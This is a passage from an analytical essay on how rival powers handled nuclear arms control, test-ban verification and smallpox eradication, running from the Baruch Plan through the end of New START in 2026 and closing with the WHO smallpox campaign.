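Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would promise never to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months each government would pass laws to punish violators. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Gromyko was still defending this position two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that control made no sense until states had decided what to prohibit. He conceded that some states might break a ban but said the same was true of every treaty. He described Baruch's Authority as an international trust under American control.

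Each side's plan required the other to take the larger risk first. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs without any reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and laboratories while the Americans went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

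The Soviet position shifted a little. In July 1946, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that by November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. One of his scientific advisers had warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The change may have been more in presentation than in policy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that in October a Soviet diplomat privately told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control.

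Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, a UN veto would not stop the others from going to war over it, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not make them willing. A world government with nuclear-armed members would face the same difficulty.

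On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Australian Delegation to the United Nations, 1946). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Delegates kept debating into 1948, but the report never took effect. Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, years before most American officials had expected.

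### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for international control to fail, and that clearer or better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented the failure. Inspection was the hardest obstacle to overcome. Inspections intrusive enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to strike the Soviet Union, at a time when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

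Also, neither government wanted an agreement badly enough. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American leaders thought they needed the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and hoped it would give them leverage in negotiations. They also expected their monopoly to last, which gave them little reason to make concessions in return for Soviet restraint. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and he believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium.

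Confusion and vanity made things worse. Baruch changed the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's. But Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required a very different world, such as one where the two countries had equal forces or their leaders worried about an arms race decades ahead. They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and that this is a single case.

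Oppenheimer also faulted his own government for the failure of international control. In a 1948 article quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), he called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation but wanted Americans to ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He thought Washington should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, and that it had preached openness while guarding its secrets.

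The episode supports Einstein's account of why rivals arm, since both governments considered the bomb vital and by the middle of 1946 were negotiating largely for propaganda. It gives less support to his remedy. The proposal included the enforcer he thought treaties needed, and it failed because the two governments did not trust each other enough to create one.

Some people preferred the other route Einstein had foreseen, domination by one power. Several American generals favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, urged the United States to threaten such a war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint to a public tired of war, overconfidence about the American lead, and the likelihood that the Soviet army would overrun Europe in response.

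### The dispute over world government

In November 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov, answered Einstein with an open letter about what they called his mistaken notions. They argued that capitalist monopolies wanted to dominate the world's markets, that national sovereignty stood in their way, and that "world government" was an attractive name for removing it. Sovereignty was a protection for the Soviet Union, which had fought off foreign armies after its revolution, and for colonial peoples, who were still struggling for independence. The four wrote that direct elections to a world assembly would not help, because in the colonies the administrators or the army would pick the delegates. They also thought that a partial world government without the Soviet Union would make war more likely.

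Einstein replied early in 1948 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He agreed that a socialist economy had advantages but refused to blame capitalism for every evil, and he warned that a socialist government could also become a tyranny. He found it odd that the four so strongly opposed anarchy in the economy yet were so attached to it between states. He argued that a country with unlimited sovereignty reserves the right to pursue its aims by war, and that avoiding total destruction had to come before any other goal.

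This was a good answer to whether the world needed a government, but it did less to settle who would control that government. Most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, had written in 1946 that any international control body would probably be American in practice. None of the four scientists could safely have contradicted Stalin in public, so their letter is poor evidence of what they privately believed. But a country that expects to lose every vote has a reason to refuse majority rule, even if the majority means well.

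The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a different argument against the idea in *The Illusion of World Government*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He argued that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, and that a government can do only a little to bind a community together. Police keep order in a city because most residents already accept the law and regard one another as members of the same society, and a police force lacks that support where no such society exists. Niebuhr also rejected the popular comparison with the American Constitution, because the thirteen states had already fought a war together and wanted to perfect a union they had begun.

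Niebuhr's objection exposes the weak point in Einstein's analogy between police within states and a world authority above them. It also undermines Einstein's hope that fear of the bomb would drive nations together. Niebuhr found no case in history of peoples forming a community out of fear of each other, though many had done so out of fear of a common enemy.

The objection has limits, because institutions sometimes help build the trust they need. In 1951 France and West Germany, enemies six years earlier, joined four other countries in placing their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. This arrangement resembled the American consultants' plan for uranium and was a step towards the European Union. But the six countries also shared a fear of the Soviet Union and depended on American protection, much as Niebuhr would have expected, whereas the United States and the Soviet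 Union had no common enemy after 1945.

### The hydrogen bomb as a technological fix

After efforts at international control failed, both countries built much larger weapons. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design three years later. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the new weapons had made a large war less likely.

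Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, asked whether engineers could get around social problems that were too hard to solve by changing people. He used the term "technological fix" for a technical solution to a social or political problem that requires little change in behaviour. A safer car saves lives even if people go on driving badly. Weinberg wrote that religious teachers had spent centuries urging people to love their neighbours, yet wars had continued. He thought the physicist Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, might have supplied the nearest thing to a fix for war, because the weapon relied on people's self-preservation instead of their goodness. Weinberg said he would "vote for the weapons technologist" if he had to choose whether religious leaders or weapons technologists had done more for peace.

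Deterrence works by threatening an attacker with losses greater than anything it could gain. If a country can suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, attacking it makes no sense. Neither side has to trust the other, inspect its laboratories or sign anything. Einstein had put some hope in the same mechanism in 1924.

The argument depends on the victim's ability to strike back. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the victim's weapons on the ground, each side would have reason to strike first in a crisis and to fear that the other was about to. Weinberg called the peace "metastable", meaning that it would hold against small disturbances but perhaps not large ones, partly because the aggressor still had this advantage. He also thought it could not last while some nations were so much poorer than others.

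He suggested more technology for both weaknesses. Civil defence would make a first strike less rewarding, and nuclear-powered desalination would let dry countries grow their own food. He estimated that about $4 billion a year could build enough plants to feed more than ten million additional people each year. Civil defence was a doubtful choice, since a country that can protect its own people has less to fear from retaliation, and its rival may build more weapons in response. Missile submarines, which an attacker could not easily find, did more to reduce the advantage of striking first.

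Weinberg thought technology could "buy time" for slower social change but could not replace politics. That is a much more modest claim than saying the hydrogen bomb had solved the problem of war.

### What the record shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. The world has avoided both without a world government. Einstein had considered war between great sovereign powers certain, so eight decades without one between the two strongest is serious evidence against his view.

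It is harder to show that the bomb was responsible. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the great powers would probably have kept the peace anyway, because the Second World War had been terrible enough to deter them and both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won. Long periods of peace also occurred before nuclear weapons existed. Europe's great powers, for example, did not fight one another from 1871 until the First World War began in 1914.

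Deterrence also prevented less than Weinberg's phrase suggests. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although by most accounts Israel already had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs. Millions died in Korea and Vietnam, where the superpowers backed opposing sides. No one used nuclear weapons in these wars, which is consistent with the idea that fear limited them.

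Deterrence did not stop the arms race either. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back. Yet the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world total passed 10,000 warheads by 1959 and reached about 70,000 in 1986. Each side kept worrying that the other might become able to destroy its forces in a first strike, so the security dilemma that Einstein described persisted during the peace that Weinberg admired. The total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly through treaties and voluntary cuts around the end of the Cold War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,240 warheads in January 2025, about 2,100 of them on high alert.

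Weapons kept ready for use can also go off, or be fired, by mistake. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program on an American warning computer made it look as if a full Soviet attack was under way. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to use many more.

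Some people conclude from these incidents that the safeguards worked, since each time a switch held or a person stopped to think, while others conclude that survival sometimes depended on one component or one officer. A different officer might have acted differently. Both readings fit the facts, and nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how often it would have led to nuclear war.

A simple calculation shows how little we can conclude from the years without nuclear war. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war has been the same every year since the Soviet test of 1949.

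| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

An annual risk of 4 percent is hard to reconcile with the absence of nuclear war. But a risk of 1 percent would have produced the same record almost half the time, and it would make a nuclear war in the coming century more likely than not. The record therefore doesn't show whether deterrence is reasonably safe or will probably fail within a long lifetime. The risk also rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, so a calm decade is weak evidence about the next confrontation. And if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so any surviving civilization's history makes its situation look somewhat safer than it was.

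The risk also depends on how many countries have the bomb. In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), Weinberg still credited hydrogen bombs and missiles with imposing peace, but he had concluded that technology alone could not stop their spread. He estimated that perhaps three dozen countries might acquire nuclear weapons over the next two generations, and wrote that people would have to invent political institutions to deal with this. Nine countries have them today, far fewer than he feared. But nine countries form 36 pairs, up from one in 1949. Most of those pairs are not hostile, but each hostile pair has its own crises and warning systems. Deterrence makes the spread worse, because the better nuclear weapons protect the countries that have them, the more reason other governments have to want them.

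## Test bans and arms limits: instruments that let rivals check each other

After the Baruch Plan for an international authority to own the world's uranium failed, governments turned to much narrower agreements. Each state would keep its weapons but promise to give up one particular activity, and the others would check that it complied, which diplomats call verification. A ban on test explosions was an obvious candidate, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and a country can't easily develop advanced weapons without one. Fallout had also frightened the public. In 1954, debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

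### The Geneva experts

On 1 July 1958, scientists from the Soviet and Western blocs met in Geneva to work out how well instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the debate from this Conference of Experts to the 1963 test ban treaty. From the start, Soviet officials treated the conference as a formality before a ban, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was possible.

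The scientists quickly agreed that sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that underwater sound would reveal tests in the oceans. A deep underground test was harder to detect, because only its seismic waves would reach a distant observer. The scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada the year before. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT), compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

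The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying nine in ten seismic events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The British suggested a five-kiloton threshold, which would need 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, and both sides accepted this. But each year, 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more could still be either earthquakes or bombs, and someone would have to visit the sites to find out.

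Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that the Soviet delegation came to accept 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 people at each, sampling flights with foreign observers on board, and the principle of inspection. One of the Soviet scientists was Nikolai Semyonov, who had signed the 1947 letter against Einstein. He amused the Western scientists by saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

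Many of the Americans had arrived expecting the Soviet Union to design a system it could cheat. Scoville left convinced that it did not plan to cheat and would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught. The three nuclear powers stopped testing later that year, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed, with its largest series ever. Seismographs could not have warned of this. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet laboratories had done much of the preliminary research during the pause.

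### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only test the experts accepted. It works badly because the ground always trembles slightly, and this noise often hides the first small movement. A host country could also fake the result by switching a few wires in the instrument, so the West refused to rely on existing Soviet stations.

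Seismologists found a much better method in the 1960s. Earthquakes and explosions both send out body waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior, and surface waves, which travel along its surface, but explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. A 1963 study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than those of any explosion with regional waves of the same size. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have reached about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than those of such an earthquake.

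Seismologists could dismiss 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes without comparing the waves, because these happened more than 30 kilometres down or well out to sea. Comparing the waves was enough to identify the rest.

### Twenty inspections or three

In 1959 none of this was known, and data from further American tests in Nevada made the problem look worse. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that the proposed network could not distinguish from a five-kiloton bomb. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

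The physicist Albert Latter then proposed a way to cheat, called decoupling. If a state set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex without breaking and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. Another American panel thought the apparent yield would fall only about tenfold. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

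The West wanted suspicious signals to trigger inspections automatically. The Soviet Union, which feared espionage, wanted a veto over each visit and later offered a fixed number. In 1961 the Americans asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis scared both governments in October 1962, President Kennedy lowered his request to between eight and ten, while Nikita Khrushchev stayed at two or three. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested using sealed automatic seismographs, known as black boxes, to help resolve the dispute. The Americans thought seven boxes might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three.

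Better seismology alone might not have produced a complete test ban in 1963. Richards and Zavales think the low opinion of seismology contributed strongly to the failure, but they also doubt that Congress would have supported a complete ban even with an agreed number of inspections. Verification could also be a convenient public reason for talks to fail. In the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, one participant remarks that a breakdown over controls would look far better in public than one over the link to wider disarmament.

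In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took ten days to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. They left out underground tests, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The text did not mention verification, since each country could watch for violations from outside with its own equipment. The American military supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continue. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but a complete ban did not come until 1996.

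The treaty did greatly reduce fallout. Even France and China, which refused to sign, eventually moved their tests underground.

Instruments could also create distrust when people misread them. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The trouble arose partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give a formula for seismic magnitude at each site, with *Y* as the yield in kilotons. In Kazakhstan the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would register about 6.08. In Nevada it is 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, and applying that formula to the Soviet signal would give a yield of more than 460 kilotons,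 three times the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at close range, and the treaty came into force two years later.

### Counting missiles from orbit

The Soviet Union was equally unwilling to let foreigners look for its missiles. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, and in May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Three months later the United States recovered the first film from a reconnaissance satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, after politicians had warned for years of a large Soviet lead.

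Satellites could check missile limits well because launchers are big and slow to build. A silo takes many months to dig and can't be moved. Shipyards build missile submarines partly in the open, where a good photograph shows the number of launch tubes. If one side began to cheat, the other would probably notice long before the military balance changed, and would have time to respond. Neither side had to trust the other or rely on a higher authority for protection.

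In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and limited their missile defences. Neither had to admit inspectors, but each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly satellites, or deliberately hide weapons from them.

But they had limited only what could be counted in photographs, and photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing under the agreement. An unratified 1979 treaty addressed this by counting every missile of a given type as carrying multiple warheads if the country had ever tested that type with them.

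Counting actual warheads required people on the ground. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory, whereas Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three brief visits a year. Instruments had improved since then, but the Soviet leadership's aims had changed more. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the system under START I, the arms reduction treaty that took effect in 1994. Satellites still did most of the monitoring, but inspectors could also make short-notice visits and keep a permanent watch at certain plants, where they checked every vehicle big enough to hold a missile. New START, which replaced the earlier limits in 2011, dropped the permanent watch and relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges.

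### The monitoring network and North Korea

In September 1996 the UN General Assembly approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and provides for an International Monitoring System with 170 seismic stations, about the number the Geneva experts had recommended. Fifty send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and the other 120 supply it on request. Other stations detect underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The gases matter because seismic waves can show that there was an explosion but can't prove that it was nuclear.

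The network's main test has been North Korea's six underground explosions between 2006 and 2017. Its seismic stations recorded all of them, from about magnitude 4.1 for the first to 6.1 for the last. Two weeks after the 2006 explosion, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. No station found any after the second, in 2009, though the seismic evidence for an explosion was clear. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, says the network, which the CTBTO runs, can now detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield.

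North Korea had never signed the treaty, and it announced its tests rather than trying to hide them. The UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each one. Near-perfect detection did not change North Korea's belief that it needed the bomb, and it kept testing until it had a weapon many times more powerful than its first.

### Mitrany's functionalism

In *A Working Peace System*, a 1943 pamphlet, the Romanian-born British scholar David Mitrany described how cooperation of this kind might lead to peace. He argued that states should set up separate international bodies for practical tasks such as transport and health, each with only the powers its task required, rather than design a world government. As people came to rely on these services, national frontiers would matter less and political unity could follow. This theory, called functionalism, reverses Einstein's order, because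 technical cooperation comes first and political trust grows out of it.

The history of verification gives some support to the idea that technical work can come before political cooperation. Scientists in Geneva reached agreements that their governments had not managed in a decade, and Scoville's opinion of Soviet intentions improved because he had watched Soviet delegates at work. Technical preparation also let politicians move quickly when they were ready. In 1963, negotiators in Moscow could start from a draft that the West had presented the year before, and the seismic network of 1996 followed a plan nearly forty years old.

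But the technical work did not steadily build trust. The Geneva agreement began to break down within five months, when the new Nevada data arrived. A second group of experts met in 1959 but could not agree on a joint conclusion, so they attached separate Soviet, British and American statements to their report. The major advances came after political events: the Cuban crisis, Gorbachev's rise and the end of the Cold War. Khrushchev was largely right when he objected in 1958 that a test ban was a political question, not a scientific one.

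Mitrany could fairly reply that weapons are the hardest case for his theory. He had in mind services that benefit everyone who uses them, whereas arms inspectors look for reasons to accuse the countries they inspect. The record on weapons supports only a weaker version of the theory, in which technical cooperation makes it easier for governments to reach an agreement they already want.

### Where the agreements stand in 2026

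New START broke down as the rivals stopped cooperating. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine, although Moscow and Washington both said they would respect the numerical limits. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

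For the first time in decades, the United States and Russia have no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons. Each government can still photograph the other's silos by satellite as well as it could before the treaty ended, but there is no longer a limit to check the photographs against. The inspections that let them count warheads ended years earlier because of a political decision. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That period passed without a new treaty, and in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

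The test-ban treaty has 188 signatories, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, China has signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no country except North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998. For most of that time, the ban has worked as a self-enforcing agreement. It suits the United States particularly well, because Americans conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports specialists' warnings that a new round of testing would let other countries catch up.

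This restraint has been under strain since late October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Officials' later statements did not clarify whether he meant explosions or missile flights. On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test, muffled by decoupling, at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for anyone to determine the cause from these data alone.

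An American official put the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. If the formula for the old Soviet site holds for such small events in China, this would match about five tonnes of explosive packed tightly in rock. If the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity that muffled its apparent yield a hundredfold, the true yield could be about 500 tonnes. A signal this faint could come from a small earthquake, an ordinary blast or a banned test. On 30 September, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026).

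Inspectors could help settle such disputes, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China instead let one another bring radiation detectors to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, urges the nuclear powers to adopt such measures. Kimball said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing this year but was probably still studying how to do it.

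Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October the United States was pressing China for such visits. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not say when it would begin, and they announced no limits on weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

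## Smallpox and COVID-19: two vaccine campaigns

In May 1958, a few weeks before Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to discuss secret nuclear tests, the Soviet deputy minister of health, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to rid the world of smallpox. Its common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. Vaccination had largely eliminated the disease in Europe and North America, but it still circulated in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. The WHO's campaign ended it in 1977, during the Cold War.

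In 2020 scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any previous vaccine, but governments then shared them badly. Effective vaccines existed for both smallpox and COVID-19, so most of the later differences between the two campaigns depended on money, organization and politics. The comparison is imperfect because no COVID-19 vaccine could have eradicated the virus, which infects animals and reinfects people.

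### Nine years from proposal to programme

In 1953, the WHO's director-general had suggested eradicating smallpox. The United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, according to the Science History Institute, and the Soviet Union had walked out of the organization. By 1958, Khrushchev wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West, and Zhdanov was part of the first Soviet delegation to attend the WHO's annual assembly.

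*A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela's history of the campaign's place in the Cold War, describes Zhdanov's argument as practical. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936 but still had hundreds of cases a year because travellers brought the virus from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Air travel exposed other rich countries in the same way, so each had to keep paying for vaccination. A single worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever. The Soviet government promised 25 million doses a year.

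The American delegation said nothing. The United States was paying for a WHO malaria campaign, which Soviet officials saw, with some reason, as a bid for influence in poor countries. The assembly endorsed smallpox eradication in 1959 but gave it only $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which paid for one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. Some countries continued anyway. *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a study of the work before 1967, describes the regional effort that the Americas had started in 1950.

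By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show that he believed in international cooperation. In May 1965 he pledged American help to end smallpox within ten years.

Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the global programme, remembered a more accidental route in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). West African governments had asked for an American measles vaccine that cost $1.75 a dose, far more than they could afford once the aid stopped. Henderson's office proposed adding smallpox vaccine, at one or two cents a dose, and covering 18 countries. This raised the cost from $7 million to $35 million over five years, and Johnson approved the full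 amount. The following year the WHO's assembly debated a ten-year plan, budgeted at $2.4 million a year, for three days and passed it by two votes.

The intensified programme began in 1967, when smallpox was killing about two million people a year. If it had started in 1959 and gone at the same pace, it would have finished eight years sooner and might have saved roughly 16 million more lives. This estimate is generous because an earlier campaign would have lacked some of the later one's tools and methods. But a suitable vaccine already existed, and the main things missing were money and American interest. Even this success therefore gives some support to the ceiling claim, that coordination failures limit how much people benefit from technology.

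### The vaccine, the needle and the ring

Liquid smallpox vaccine spoiled quickly in heat. In the 1950s Leslie Collier, of the Lister Institute in London, worked out how to freeze-dry it in commercial quantities, and his product could survive more than a month at 37°C. Few laboratories had adopted the method by 1967, when perhaps four-fifths of the vaccine intended for the eradication programme was seriously substandard. Dutch and Canadian laboratories began testing samples, consultants wrote a production manual, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, supplied freeze-drying machines. By 1973 all the vaccine met the standard.

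The other new tool was the bifurcated needle, which holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs. Vaccinators pricked the skin with it several times, using only a quarter of the usual dose, so 25 million standard doses could protect 100 million people. A new vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate about 500 people a day, and more than 95 percent of the vaccinations succeeded.

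At first the programme relied mainly on vaccinating whole populations. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for that, so he vaccinated people around the known cases instead, and the outbreak stopped. This method became known as ring vaccination, or surveillance and containment.

Ring vaccination began with finding cases. Clinics reported every week, and searchers showed a picture of a child with smallpox at markets and schools. Children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages. When searchers found a case, a small team went there, isolated the patient, and vaccinated the household. The team then listed the people who had been near the patient since the illness began, and vaccinated them and the neighbours. It also asked where the patient had caught the disease, which often revealed an unreported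 outbreak. The team watched the area for several weeks and started a new ring around any new case.

Smallpox suited this method because it spread fairly slowly. People usually became ill about 12 days after catching it and were not very infectious before then. Vaccination in the first few days after exposure generally still worked. Almost everyone who could pass on the virus had a visible rash.

A simple calculation shows why ring vaccination needed so much less vaccine. If each patient infects five others when no one is immune, mass vaccination alone can stop the disease only when at least 80 percent of people are immune, so that each patient infects no more than one other. If only half are immune, each patient infects 2.5 others and the disease keeps spreading. But if a team prevents more than 60 percent of those infections, each patient infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak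 dies out.

India was a severe test of the method because reports passed slowly through a chain of offices, and some officials changed them. The programme therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. They found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search. The world's last natural case was that of Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, on 26 October 1977, though a laboratory escape in England killed one person in 1978. An independent commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's assembly declared it in May 1980.

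The smallpox programme used more than two billion doses of vaccine, most of them from the Soviet Union. It cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, which it no longer had.

### How two hostile powers managed it

Smallpox could be eradicated only if every country stopped its transmission. By 1973, only five countries still had regular transmission, but every other country had to keep vaccinating because of them. Bangladesh had been free of smallpox for more than a year when refugees returning from India after the 1971 war brought it back.

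Such a problem can still be easier to solve than an arms race, because no government wants to keep the disease. A state that fails to control smallpox gains no advantage over its neighbours, so they don't need to watch for cheating as they would with a hidden bomb. The last countries to have smallpox were poor and had many other diseases to deal with, so richer countries paid for part of the work.

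Only the Soviet Union could make enough vaccine, while the United States supplied much of the money and many of the specialists. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian in charge, and Henderson worried that they would stop their donations. Instead, the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, told him that they had checked him out and would support him fully. Henderson, in turn, publicly credited the Soviet Union with starting the programme and dealt with faults in its vaccine privately. Diplomats from both countries pressed local officials who were slow to cooperate.

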